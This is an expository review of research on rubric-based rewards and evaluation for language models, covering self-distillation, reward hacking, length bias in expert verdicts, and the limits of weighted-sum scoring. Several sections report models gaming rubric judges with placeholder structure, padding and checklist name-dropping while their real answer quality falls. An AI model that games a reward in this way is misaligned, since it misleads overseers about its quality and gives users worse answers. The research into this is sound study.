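Most of the ComplexConstraints prompts also require little of the judgment an editor uses. Business writing and scheduling make up 61% of the training set, and creative writing 6%. The experiment is good evidence that rubrics can teach a model to keep track of many demands at once, but it provides little evidence about whether they can teach taste.

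### Giving the rubric to the model as text

Reinforcement learning reduces a rubric to one number per answer. A score of 0.81 doesn't show which sentence contained the wrong dose, and the update applies to every word. Rezaei and colleagues avoid this by having a model read the rubric instead of having a judge use it to score answers.

The method starts with two copies of the same model. The student copy receives only the prompt. The teacher copy, which doesn't change during training, receives the prompt and the rubric, with an instruction to satisfy the criteria without referring to them. The student writes an answer. At each token, the teacher calculates how probable every possible next token would be, given the rubric and the words the student has written so far. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, without a judge ever scoring the answer.

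Suppose the student has written "I was" in the kitchen scene. The teacher's prompt has an item against announcing what the reader should feel, so the teacher would probably assign "terrified" a lower probability than the student does. Training would lower the student's probability for that word there, without penalising the good sentence about the kettle.

The method depends on how much the model improves when it can see the rubric. Seeing the rubric raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on medical prompts from 33% to 78% of the available credit. Across four models, training passed on only about 20% of the improvement on medical prompts and 11% on science prompts to the student, which works without the rubric.

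This was still enough to match reinforcement learning with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Self-distillation raised medical scores by an average of 6.1 points, against 5.9 for reinforcement learning, and science scores by 4.9 points, against 4.5. Rezaei and colleagues reasonably treat these results as a tie, since most of them come from single runs. When they used a stronger judge, reinforcement learning reached 39.2% on science and self-distillation 35.9%, while the two remained level on medicine.

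They also had a language model check the factual claims in one model's medical answers. Before training, 30.5% of the claims were false. The share rose to 45.1% after reinforcement learning and to 35.1% after self-distillation. Answers also grew longer, from about 16 claims each to 38 after reinforcement learning and 26 after self-distillation, so both trained models made more false claims per answer than before.

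Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) developed a similar method at Yale in *Rethinking Reward Supervision*, and list no data company among their affiliations. They first train a model to write a rubric from the question alone, then give its rubrics to the teacher. They argue that a rubric is better than a reference solution because a solution shows only one route, and training pulls a student that takes another valid route back towards it. Their model averaged 70.6 over six science and reasoning benchmarks, compared with 69.7 with a teacher that saw a reference solution and 69.6 with reinforcement learning on rubric scores. These results fit their argument, but the margins are about one point.

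A direct comparison by Rezaei and colleagues gives stronger evidence for the same argument. They gave one teacher the rubric and another a good answer that the same model had written while able to see the rubric. The rubric led to scores 2 to 3 points higher than the answer did.

The choice between rubrics and rationales matters less in self-distillation, because the teacher needs only a text that improves its answers. The editor's note might do that as well as a list of criteria, but neither team tried giving the teacher an expert's free-text explanation.

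### Learning to please the judge

A model that trains against a rubric for long enough can learn to satisfy the judge without writing better answers. This is a form of reward hacking, which *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) defines as pursuing an unexpected and undesirable strategy that scores highly but isn't the intended behaviour.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured how this happens. They trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics, with GPT-4o mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, they gave the models new prompts from other benchmarks and had both GPT-4o mini and a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the answers.

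Both judges' scores rose at first. On the medical test, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o mini's kept rising to 72%. On the science test, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger judge can be wrong, but a fixed difference in strictness would have lowered its scores throughout, not made them fall after a peak. Late in training, the answers consisted largely of repeated headings and placeholder lists, which met the criteria about structure.

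The problem was partly due to the criteria. Yang and colleagues used a public collection of machine-generated rubrics, and they reproduce one for a question about the age at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common dislocation. One item requires the exact phrase "ligament laxity". Another requires two synonyms for the injury to appear at least twice each. A paediatrician would be unlikely to ask for either, and a model can satisfy both without understanding the question. The experiment therefore doesn't show how quickly a model would learn to exploit criteria that experts had written and tested.

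Yang and colleagues propose leaving out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, a remedy that Scale AI publicised in September 2026. All the answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns a reward only some of the time, while a generally better answer scores well whichever criteria remain.

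For the 8-billion-parameter model, dropping about half the criteria raised the average score given by the stronger judge late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science. The science score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all criteria were kept. Dropping 60% of the criteria was worse than dropping none, probably because too little of the rubric remained to describe a good answer.

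Randomly removing criteria works less well when some are near-duplicates. If three criteria state the same requirement and each independently has a 50% chance of removal, all three are removed only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and removed each group as a unit, which added 0.8 to 2.8 points.

Dropout only slightly raised the best score a model reached during training, from 31.2% to 31.5% on medicine and from 67.5% to 69.8% on science. A developer would get most of the same benefit by regularly scoring the model with a stronger judge and stopping training when those scores began to fall. Nearly all the configurations had only one training run, and no human expert graded the answers.

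Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, explain why a rubric that works well early in training can fail later. Reinforcement learning usually includes a penalty for moving too far from the original model. In the standard mathematical solution, the trained model's probability of giving an answer y is proportional to

π₀(y) × e^(r(y)/β)

Here π₀(y) is the answer's original probability, r(y) is its reward, and β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 0.1, an answer with a reward of 1 gets about 148 times as large a boost as an answer with a reward of 0.5. The model therefore soon produces mainly very high-scoring answers, and mistakes in grading poor answers stop mattering. In their calculations, a reward that ranked only the best 10% of answers correctly came close to the ideal result after moderate training, while a reward that was right about everything except the best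 answers eventually led to collapse.

Rubrics can fail to separate two very good answers, because both may satisfy every item and tie. To break such ties, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 compare pairs of strong answers and add criteria for the differences it found. For a patient with serious symptoms, it added a requirement to recommend urgent imaging, which only one of two tied answers had met. The trained model's results began to collapse after about 60 steps with the original rubrics, and after about 160 with rubrics refined over several rounds on varied answers.

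The refined rubrics were still poor at telling strong answers apart. They picked the answer that an overall judge preferred in 47.9% of such pairs, up from 40.3%, with ties counted as errors. For weaker answers, the figure was 69.8%. GPT-4.1 also both wrote the rubrics and judged the trained models, so agreement with human experts could be lower. Zhang and colleagues used a model to tell excellent answers from very good ones, although this is where an expert's help would be most valuable.

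## The case for collecting verdicts and letting a model supply the reasons

An editor can choose between two drafts of a scene soon after reading them, but writing a note or a rubric takes much longer. Some researchers would therefore ask only for the choice and let the editor go on to the next pair. A language model then reads both drafts and the verdict, and writes either reasoning that leads to that verdict or a list of criteria that the chosen draft meets and the other doesn't.

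This approach only works if experts are good at giving quick verdicts on whole works. JudgmentBench (Yang et al.) traces the idea to the psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who observed in 1927 that people compare two things more reliably than they assign an absolute value to one. Later research on marking students' work found that comparisons can pick up qualities that are hard to specify beforehand, such as creativity and persuasiveness.

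### Comparing and scoring legal work

To find out whether lawyers judge better by comparing answers or by scoring them, Yang and colleagues needed answers whose quality they already knew, because treating the lawyers' preferences as the truth would have made comparisons win by definition. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write answers to all 30 tasks, telling it to make each one excellent, good or intermediate on six qualities, including analytical depth, precision and nuance. A lawyer with over 30 years' experience checked that the differences between the levels resembled those in junior lawyers' work. The differences were deliberately subtle, and GPT-5.4 picked the excellent answer over the good one only 69% of the time.

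Harvey, a legal AI company, supplied the tasks and the rubrics, which legal experts had written and other experts had reviewed. One task was to rewrite an indemnification clause in the client's favour, and another was to draft questions for prospective jurors. The 51 lawyers who judged the answers had a median of 10 years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each quality level and made three judgments, either scoring each answer with the rubric or comparing each pair. No lawyer used both methods on the same task. The lawyers produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 comparisons.

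| Measure | Comparisons | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate of the better answer | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A rank correlation of 1 means a method put the three levels in the intended order on every task, and random orders would average 0. Guessing would give a win rate of 50%. Comparisons therefore look far better on one measure and only somewhat better on the other.

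The difference comes mostly from pooling. The win rate counts each judgment separately, while the rank correlation first combines all the judgments on a task. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 comparisons per task. If each lawyer independently has a 67% chance of choosing the better answer, a majority of 17 will be right about 93% of the time, compared with about 64% if each has a 54% chance. The real results were similar, with pooled comparisons ordering two levels correctly on 83% to 97% of tasks, depending on the levels, and pooled rubric scores on 53% to 60%. The correlation is also sensitive to small mistakes because there are only three levels, and swapping two neighbours cuts it from 1 to 0.5.

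Because the 0.908 applies to a panel of lawyers taken together and the 66.9% to one lawyer looking at one pair, a developer who plans to collect a single verdict per pair should expect something closer to the lower figure.

The rubrics did badly largely because their criteria rarely gave the answers different scores. In about three-quarters of the comparisons on a single criterion, the better and worse answers received the same number of points. When an excellent answer was compared with an intermediate one, it got more points only 14.1% of the time and fewer 10.5% of the time. The researchers examined 84 of the criteria and found that most matched the six qualities they had varied, mainly completeness. If a criterion is whether a memo mentions a clause, three memos that all mention it will get the same score.

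This may count against Harvey's rubrics more than against rubrics in general, since the researchers tested only that set. They also didn't ask lawyers to read the rubric and then give one overall rating, the method that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues.

Yang and colleagues suggest that lawyers may do better when comparing answers because comparisons capture skill they can't easily put into words, or because comparing two answers is easier than scoring one. The advantage was smallest among lawyers with at least 20 years' experience, who chose the better answer 55.7% of the time when comparing and 50.6% when scoring. This fits the second explanation better, since these lawyers should have gained the most if unspoken skill were the main reason.

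### How much of the advantage was length

The better answer was also the longer one in 99.3% of the original pairs. Length could have influenced the lawyers, although they clearly didn't always choose the longer answer, or they would have scored far above 66.9%.

To test this, Yang and colleagues had 12 of the lawyers judge 300 of their earlier pairs again. The excellent answer stayed the same, but Claude rewrote the weaker answer to be longer than the excellent one, by roughly as much as it had been shorter. The lawyers chose the excellent answer in 43.7% of these pairs, down from 70.3% the first time.

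The researchers estimated the role of length by assuming that being longer helps the excellent answer exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

before = 50% + Q + L

after = 50% + Q − L

The part of the preference that goes with length (L) is estimated at 13.3 percentage points and everything else (Q) at 7.0, so length accounts for about 66% of the original advantage over chance. This estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of about 43% to 94%.

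Some of the preference for length may have been reasonable, because a longer legal answer can cover more exceptions and risks. The lawyers had a good reason to change their minds if the new versions added useful analysis. But if the extra words were padding, the new versions were worse than the old ones, and length influenced the lawyers even more than estimated.

With length balanced, the same formula implies a win rate of 57.0%, not far above the 54.2% for rubrics. This makes the original gap much less impressive, but it doesn't show that the advantage of comparisons disappears, because the two figures come from different judgments and length may have raised the rubric scores too.

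Length probably matters even more for language-model judges. Claude Opus 4.8 chose the better answer 89.0% of the time when comparing answers and 46.5% when scoring them with the rubric. All eight models the researchers tried did better by comparing, but the researchers didn't repeat the length experiment with the models.

These results show a risk of training on bare verdicts, since a reward model trained on the lawyers' choices could learn to favour long memos. Yang and colleagues trained no models. They also had no condition in which lawyers wrote free-text reasons, so we can't tell whether writing a sentence of explanation would have made the lawyers less susceptible to length, or at least shown when length was affecting them.

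### Reconstructing the reasoning behind a rating

Most existing datasets contain ratings without explanations. In *Through the Judge's Eyes*, Zhang and colleagues propose having a model supply the missing reasoning. They gave DeepSeek-R1 the original rating guidelines and a text, such as a short story, and had it reason to a rating 16 times. They kept the first attempt that reached the same rating as the human and discarded the rest. In one attempt they kept, the model's reasoning describes a story's imagery as vivid but its changes of scene as jarring, and ends with a rating of 2 out of 5 for engagement.

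They then trained a smaller model, with about 8 billion parameters, to write the trace followed by the rating. They measured the result with Kendall's tau, a rank correlation that is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. They tested eight kinds of rating, and the table shows four of them and the average of all eight.

| Ratings | Original model | Trained on ratings only | Trained on traces and ratings |
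|---|---|---|---|
| Story complexity | 0.177 | 0.329 | 0.463 |
| Story engagement | 0.275 | 0.166 | 0.048 |
| Student essays | 0.202 | 0.283 | 0.322 |
| Chatbot helpfulness | 0.176 | 0.072 | 0.264 |
| Average of all eight | 0.197 | 0.191 | 0.281 |

The traces helped on most tasks, but agreement remained low, and the model became much worse on story engagement. Zhang and colleagues suspect the engagement data contained too few good examples. Another possibility is that people find stories engaging for reasons a model has trouble reconstructing.

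Training on ratings alone brought no improvement on average, but this doesn't establish that the traces are essential, because the comparison changed two things at once. The ratings-only model had no traces to learn from, and it also had to rate immediately, although its developers had originally trained it to reason before answering. Zhang and colleagues attribute its poor results to the lack of reasoning at the time of rating.

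A better control would train a model on verdicts while still letting it reason. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026) trained two judges this way in *C2*, as a baseline for their own method. Each judge wrote its reasoning before choosing between two answers, and it was rewarded for matching the recorded preference and for using the right output format. Average accuracy across four benchmarks rose from 45.3% to 55.0% for one judge but went from 75.0% to 74.7% for the other. Verdicts can therefore be enough to improve a weak judge, even when no one supplies reasoning traces.

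Zhang and colleagues also used their traces to rewrite the rating guidelines, which helps with commercial models that outsiders can't retrain. A model summarised ten traces for each rating level into step-by-step instructions. It then extracted short criticisms from 50 traces per level. The researchers grouped similar criticisms and had a model write a fuller scale from the most typical ones. A 2 for complexity originally meant "somewhat simple with few elaborate elements". The new scale adds that the elements are underdeveloped, fragmented or disconnected.

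With the new guidelines, the average correlation between four large models and the human ratings rose from 0.316 to 0.361. The models also agreed more with one another, with their reliability score rising from 0.580 to 0.621. The improvement is modest, but it shows that a developer can get a more detailed rubric from old ratings without asking anyone to write one.

### When the verdict matches and the reasons may not

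A trace that ends in the right rating may have little to do with how the person reached that rating. On a five-point scale, a model that picked ratings at random would match the human rating at least once in 16 attempts about 97% of the time. If it chose at random between two scenes, half of its first attempts would match. DeepSeek-R1 doesn't pick at random, but the calculation shows that filtering for matches rules out little by itself. Zhang and colleagues say that a match makes a trace more plausible without guaranteeing it, and they didn't test whether the traces resembled the raters' thoughts.

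In the kitchen scene, a model might choose A because it is shorter or less violent. Its trace would pass the filter, even though the editor chose A because of how this particular girl tells the story. If the neighbour from the editor's note were telling the story instead, a model that had learned to prefer restraint would choose the wrong draft.

An experiment by Zhang and colleagues suggests that reasons can be useful even if they aren't the rater's actual reasons. They showed a model the human rating and had it explain how someone might have arrived at it, which is post-hoc rationalization by design. They then removed any mention of the rating from the explanations and kept only those from which another model could still infer it. Guidelines based on these explanations improved the correlation with human ratings on all three tasks they tried. For chatbot correctness, the correlation rose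 from 0.354 to 0.376, a slightly larger gain than with ordinary traces, although the average error also grew.

This is useful if the goal is only to have a model reproduce ratings, but much less useful for learning how experts judge, because an explanation that a model invented after seeing the answer can produce the same improvement.

The ratings also limit what a trace can represent. When several people had rated a text, Zhang and colleagues used the median rating and dropped texts on which the raters disagreed strongly. A reconstructed trace explains a compromise rating that may not reflect any one person's reasoning, and the most disputed texts are left out of training. Also, the story raters were crowd workers, although professional translators rated the translations.

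Zhang and colleagues propose that future raters could read several model-written traces and choose the one closest to their own thinking. This would take less effort than writing a rationale and would give some evidence about the rater's reasons. The team hasn't tested this, and a rater might well accept a fluent explanation that hadn't occurred to them.

### Explaining experts from what they do

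If experts struggle to report how they judge, their behaviour may be a better source than their explanations. The tutoring study by Cho and colleagues seems to support this. The guide that GPT-4o inferred from 320 exchanges led to better replies than the one based on interviews with four experts.

Each novice in the study replied to five mistakes after reading one of the guides or only some examples. GPT-4o scored each reply from 0 to 10 for usefulness and for caring, and the researchers compared the reply's average score with that of an expert's reply to the same mistake. Novices who saw only examples scored 0.84 points below the experts, and those who read the interview guide scored 0.43 points below. Those who read GPT-4o's guide scored 0.09 points above the experts, a difference too small to distinguish from zero. Before rounding, GPT-4o's guide improved scores by 0.517 points more than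 the interview guide did.

Most of this improvement was in caring, where novices with GPT-4o's guide scored 0.818 points higher than those with the interview guide. The difference in usefulness was not statistically significant. The wording of the guides probably explains why. GPT-4o's eight steps include acknowledging the child's effort at the start and offering encouragement at the end. About 60% of the replies from people with this guide began with phrases like "Great job" or "Good try". The interview guide lists ten strategies, such as "Provide a hint" and "Encourage the student", without telling a beginner when to use them.

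This is useful advice for a new tutor, and eight experienced tutors who checked a sample of replies largely agreed with GPT-4o about which were caring. But experts can put into words the advice to praise a child's effort. It seems more likely that the earlier interviewers asked about strategy and wrote down the answers in a form that beginners couldn't use.

Cho and colleagues included a control that makes this explanation more plausible. They had GPT-4o write replies using general tips on correcting students, taken from a college's web page for training tutors. These replies scored about as well overall as the ones it wrote with the guide based on expert behaviour. Replies written with the guide scored 0.404 points higher for usefulness, but those written with the web page were more caring. The expert exchanges therefore added something specific to mathematics, but the more caring replies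 from the web page offset this in the overall score.

The experiment also gave GPT-4o more information than a system that collects only verdicts would. The model was shown an expert's reply, which is a worked example of what to do, next to a weaker one. For the kitchen scene, this would be like having an editor rewrite Scene B. An editor who only picks A gives the model much less to learn from, and Cho and colleagues didn't test whether GPT-4o could write a good guide from choices alone.

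### Drawing criteria from comparisons

A model can also turn verdicts into a rubric, which is easier to inspect than thousands of separate explanations. However, a judge with a bad rubric can do worse than a judge with no rubric. Kawabata and Sugawara showed this with two small models that wrote rubrics and used them to choose between answers. They made the test hard by using pairs in which the worse answer had the more attractive style. GPT-5 graded the rubrics, and the researchers compared good and bad ones on the same 300 pairs.

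| Rubric given to the judge | Accuracy of Tulu3-8B | Accuracy of Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3% | 61.0% |
| Chosen at random | 48.3% | 62.4% |
| Rated high quality | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| Rated low quality | 39.6% | 49.3% |

The results are partly circular. GPT-5 graded each rubric partly on how well it separated the preferred answer from the rejected one, so rubrics that pointed to the right answer were bound to get high grades. Even so, the judges followed the low-quality rubrics when they could have ignored them, which lowered accuracy by more than ten points for both models.

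Kawabata and Sugawara use recorded preferences to filter out such rubrics. For each pair of answers, a model writes 16 rubrics, and they measure how far each one moves a judge towards the preferred answer:

m(r) = log P(preferred answer, given rubric r) − log P(rejected answer, given rubric r)

A rubric counts as helpful if it makes this margin positive and larger than it was without a rubric, and as misleading if it makes the margin negative and lower than it was without one. The most helpful and most misleading rubrics for each pair become training examples. One copy of the model learns to write helpful rubrics, and another learns to recognise misleading ones and judge without them.

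This raised average accuracy across the four benchmarks from 55.0% to 58.3% for Tulu3-8B and from 74.7% to 78.5% for Qwen3-8B. With rubrics from a model four times as large, Tulu3-8B reached 70.4% and Qwen3-8B reached 78.4%, so the method matched the larger model's rubrics for the stronger judge but fell far short for the weaker one. In the kitchen scene, the editor's verdict would be enough to reject a rubric that rewarded graphic detail. It would not be enough to reject one that rewarded brevity, which would require other pairs in which the editor preferred the longer draft.

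Criteria can also come from comparisons that a model makes during training. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* starts with a rubric written by people and adds to it during training. At each step, the current model and an earlier version answer the same prompt. Another model, o3-mini, compares eight pairs of their answers, lists differences that the rubric doesn't cover, and writes new criteria with weights. The method then removes duplicates and adds about eight criteria to the rubric for that prompt.

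Suppose a prompt asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric only requires the answer to mention that limewater turns milky. An answer that mentions this gets full marks whether it also includes an irrelevant fact about solubility or a helpful point about the test. Comparing answers can turn either difference into a criterion. The researchers also hoped to catch tricks that appear only during training, such as adding praise for the answer's own relevance.

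They support the method with a short mathematical argument. If the true quality of an answer is a weighted sum of criteria, the error in each training update is at most proportional to the total weight of the criteria missing from the rubric. Adding the right criteria therefore lowers the limit on this error. The argument depends on quality being a weighted sum, which Zou and Xu deny, and on the new criteria being correct.

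The added criteria raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 61.0% to 63.2% on held-out general prompts, and from 39.2% to 41.5% on expert science and mathematics prompts. Its win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a model compares answers, rose from 46.4% to 55.0%. The length-adjusted win rate rose only from 28.0% to 30.4%, so longer answers probably explain much of the unadjusted gain.

The study also compared rubrics written by people with rubrics that o3-mini wrote for the same prompts. Training on the human-written rubrics gave scores of 61.0% and 39.2% on the two held-out sets, against 58.8% and 37.1% for the model-written ones. This is evidence that human authors can improve the training data, although the tests also used human-written rubrics, which may have favoured models trained on similar ones. On GPQA-Diamond, which has fixed answers, training on the model-written rubrics gave slightly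 better results.

OnlineRubrics doesn't use experts' verdicts, because o3-mini makes all the comparisons. If o3-mini misses what makes a scene work, the new criteria will miss it too. An editor could first pick the better response in some of the pairs and let the model explain those choices, but the researchers didn't try this.

Researchers at Meta took their verdicts from work that experts had already published. According to Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026), a news report on their method, the researchers removed a section from a computer science paper, had a model write a replacement, and compared the two. Language-model judges preferred the replacement in 63.5% to 84.6% of comparisons. When GPT-5.6 wrote a rubric for the task, the replacement scored higher every time. These rubrics tended to penalise the human authors for deliberate omissions, much as the form with preset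 dimensions penalised Scene A for lacking vividness.

The Meta team assumed that the expert's section should score higher than the model's and revised the instructions for writing rubrics until it did. They first tried this on 52 sections from 13 papers. Over seven rounds, the experts' sections went from 4.2 points behind the model's to 2.76 points ahead on held-out papers. The team then trained Qwen3.5-27B against the new rubrics and repeated the process to find weaknesses in its improved writing.

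The assumption saves a lot of expert time because nobody has to judge the pairs. But some published introductions are bad, and the method would still search for reasons to prefer them. It could also find criteria that only detect features of human writing, which a model could learn to imitate without writing a better introduction.

On the team's own rubrics, where human writing scores 10, the trained model scored 9.60 for paper sections. For Wikipedia articles it improved only from 2.7 to 4.0, while GPT-5.6 scored 7.9 without this training. The human evidence consists of 38 blind judgments. Researchers preferred the trained model's version of sections from their own papers to the untrained model's 16 times out of 18, and readers preferred its stories 19 times out of 20. In Novaknown's account of these tests, people compared the model only with its untrained version, so we don't know whether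 they would like its writing as much as the experts'.

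## Whether separate scores lose the links between qualities

The editor's form ranked the two kitchen scenes wrongly because it had no way to record that Scene A's low score for vividness was a merit. Zou and Xu argue mathematically that every rubric has this problem, and if they are right, better weights can't fix it.

They start from the usual weighted sum of separate scores. In their notation, x is a choice the author makes, and y₁ to yₙ are the constraints on it, such as what the character is like and what the plot has set up. What matters is how well x fits all the constraints at once. According to Zou and Xu, a rubric approximates this by multiplying how well x fits each constraint alone:

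P(x | y₁, …, yₙ) ≈ P(x | y₁) × … × P(x | yₙ)

Scoring each quality separately would be reasonable if the qualities acted independently, but some argue that in fiction they don't. A character's psychology shapes what can plausibly happen next, the events limit the tone, and the tone shapes the theme.

Zou and Xu compare the problem to a basic fact of statistics, that marginal distributions don't determine a joint distribution. A marginal distribution shows how common each value of one quality is, and a joint distribution shows how common each combination of values is. If half the scenes in an anthology are violent and half are restrained, with some possibly being both, then all of the violent scenes could be restrained or none of them could be. The marginal distributions would be the same in either case. They conclude that a weighted sum omits the interactions between qualities, whatever the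 weights.

### A preference no sum can express

Their conclusion about weighted sums is correct, as a small example proves. Let v be 1 if a scene's event is violent, such as a beating, and 0 if it is happy, such as a birthday party. Let r be 1 if the telling is restrained and 0 if it is open and detailed. The editor likes restraint for the beating and openness for the party.

| Scene | v | r | Verdict |
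|---|---|---|---|
| Beating, restrained telling | 1 | 1 | Good |
| Party, open telling | 0 | 0 | Good |
| Beating, open telling | 1 | 0 | Bad |
| Party, restrained telling | 0 | 1 | Bad |

An additive score gives some number of points f(v) for the event and some number g(r) for the telling, so S(v, r) = f(v) + g(r). Adding the scores of the two good scenes gives f(1) + g(1) + f(0) + g(0). Adding the scores of the two bad scenes gives the same four numbers, so

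S(1,1) + S(0,0) = S(1,0) + S(0,1)

If both good scenes scored higher than both bad ones, the left side would be larger than the right. So no additive score can rank the scenes as the editor does.

An additive score gets at most two of the four comparisons between good and bad scenes right. If restraint earns points, the restrained beating correctly outscores the graphic one, but the flat party wrongly outscores the lively one. If restraint loses points, both results reverse. Scoring violence also gets one comparison right and one wrong, whether violence earns or loses points.

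A sum of separate scores can still rank the two kitchen scenes correctly, because both describe a beating and rewarding restraint is enough to pick the better one. The mistake would appear later, when a model trained on that reward used the same clipped sentences to describe a birthday party.

Adding a term for the interaction between the two scores, their product vr, solves the problem. The formula S = 1 − v − r + 2vr gives 1 to both good scenes and 0 to both bad ones, using only the same two separate scores.

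### Where the argument goes wrong

A weighted sum requires a condition on preferences, not the statistical independence that Zou and Xu blame. Roughly, when options differ in some qualities and have the same levels of the others, someone's ranking of them must not depend on what those shared levels are. Decision theorists worked out this condition, notably Gérard Debreu in 1960 and Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa in their 1976 textbook, *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. The editor breaks it by preferring restraint when the event is a beating and openness when it is a party.

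Either kind of independence can hold without the other. Clear medical answers may also tend to be accurate, which makes clarity and accuracy statistically dependent, but adding their scores still ranks the answers properly if more of each is always better and the two trade off at a constant rate. If 100 scenes included 25 of each combination in the table, violence and restraint would be statistically independent, but adding their scores would still fail to rank the scenes properly.

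A completed form records which combination of scores each scene received. Marginal distributions discard that information, so the comparison with them fails too. Scene A's scores of 4, 2, 5 and 4 stay together in one row, and a set of such rows is a sample from the joint distribution. The combinations would be lost only if someone reported just the average of each column.

Decision analysts already have rules that use these combinations. One is the Choquet integral, which *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) describes as a generalisation of the weighted sum that can also represent interactions and vetoes. The integral assigns weights to groups of criteria as well as to single ones. *BACQ* (2024), a proposal for benchmarking quantum computers, uses a version with extra terms for pairs of criteria. One term depends on the lower of two scores, so both must be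 high to earn full credit, while another depends on the higher, so one high score is enough.

*As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (2019) applies the Choquet integral to a dean's preferences among students with marks in mathematics and physics. The integral could represent the dean's ranking of one group of three students and of a second group. But the interaction between the two subjects could change with the level of the marks, which required a more general rule.

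A drawback of these rules is that someone may have to supply a large number of parameters, as *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024) notes in using the Choquet integral to rank countries. Ten criteria form 1,022 groups that need a weight, not counting the empty group and the full set. The study considers only interactions between pairs, which would reduce the number of weights to 54 for ten criteria.

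The standard Choquet integral also can't express the editor's preference. Adding a criterion to a group never lowers the group's weight, so a higher score can never reduce the total. That suits marks in physics, but the editor thinks restraint improves the beating scene and spoils the party scene. The formula with the product can express this preference because it lets a quality raise or lower a scene's total.

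A harder problem arises when the form has no column for something that matters. The editor's form, for example, has none for who tells the story or what happens. If two scenes get identical rows, every formula gives them the same total, even if the editor would print one and reject the other. Zou and Xu make a similar point using educational researcher Samuel Messick's term "construct underrepresentation", which means a test covers only part of what it is supposed to measure. Missing columns are a better argument against preset dimensions than the one about independence.

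### Writing the link into a criterion

A rubric can also state the link directly. The criterion "the telling fits the event" is true of both good scenes in the table and false of both bad ones. Because the criterion already includes the interaction, a weighted sum can now rank all four scenes correctly.

However, applying the criterion requires knowing what fits. A judge model that fails to infer why the girl turns off the kettle could easily mark Scene A down. "If the event is violent, the telling holds back" would be easier to apply, but it covers only half of the table.

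Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, tested how much this kind of rewriting helps. They took rubrics in which some criteria depend on others. For example, an answer shouldn't get full credit for using evidence if its facts are wrong. They wrote these conditions into the dependent criteria and trained models on the usual weighted sum of the criterion scores.

Stating the links in words raised the average score across three benchmarks in medicine, writing and law, and across two small models, from 66.5 to 70.2. The paper's own method, which leaves the wording alone and changes how the scores combine, reached 73.3, so stating the links achieved a little over half of that improvement. A likely reason for the remaining gap is that it is harder for a judge to check a condition and a requirement together than one at a time.

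### When easy points make up for a vital failure

Weighted sums also let an answer make up for failing one criterion by meeting others, as when the answer with the wrong bicarbonate dose still earned most of the reward. This can happen even when more of every quality is better. Suppose a parent asks about a baby's fever. The rubric gives a weight of 4 to the vital criterion, explaining when to seek urgent care, and a weight of 2 to each of three pieces of general advice. An answer that misses only the vital criterion scores 6 out of 10, or 0.6, the same as an answer that meets the vital criterion and only one other.

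A sum can express this preference, unlike the editor's. If the vital weight rises from 4 to 7, the first answer scores 6 out of 13 and the second 9 out of 13. When a vital criterion outweighs all the others combined, an answer that meets it always ranks above one that fails it. But the answer that fails it still gets almost half of the reward, and a model in training can keep raising that part by adding easy material.

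*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of this in medicine. It trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum and scored the model's answers in two ways. Coverage was the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, which resemble the training criteria. Appropriateness was the score on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, graded both.

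Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When told "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Judges that saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's medical answers, DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 66% of the time and GPT-5.6-luna about 94%.

The researchers could see the cause before training began. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 cases and recorded how the reward changed. Naming an item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, and deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

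### Criteria that must hold together

A gate prevents compensation by withholding the reward whenever an essential criterion fails. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, multiply the weighted sum by a number m that is either 1 or 0:

reward = m × (w₁s₁ + … + wₙsₙ)

They set m to 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria earn only partial credit. The fever answer that omits urgent care would get 0, while the one that includes it would keep its 0.6. A separate check sets the reward to 0 for faults such as endless repetition.

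They used the rubric method to train a model that answers questions about images, and compared it with one trained only on whether the final answer was correct. The rubric method's average score across 15 benchmarks was higher by 1.3, 1.7 and 0.8 points with three different training sets. They also changed how the judge checks criteria and how scores are spread within a batch, and their main results don't separate the effect of the gate from these changes.

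*RUBAS* (2026), a method for training AI agents to act safely, uses a more limited gate. If an agent breaks a strict criterion, the whole dimension containing that criterion gets a penalty score, but the other dimensions still add their points.

The theory in *Calibrated Surprise* fits gates surprisingly well. Zou and Xu argue that few creative choices satisfy intent, audience and reality together, so those that do will be hard to predict for anyone who doesn't know the constraints. They measure this with mutual information, which is how much knowing the constraints reduces uncertainty about a choice. Good literary passages scored higher than deliberately degraded versions in all 20 pairs they tried. A weighted sum might have ranked the pairs the same way, because degraded passages are likely to be worse on most separate qualities too.

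Satisfying several constraints together is something separate scores can represent if the rule multiplies them. *QUIET*, which builds on this theory, does so when it scores how a model fills a gap in a story:

score = satisfaction × (1 + surprise)

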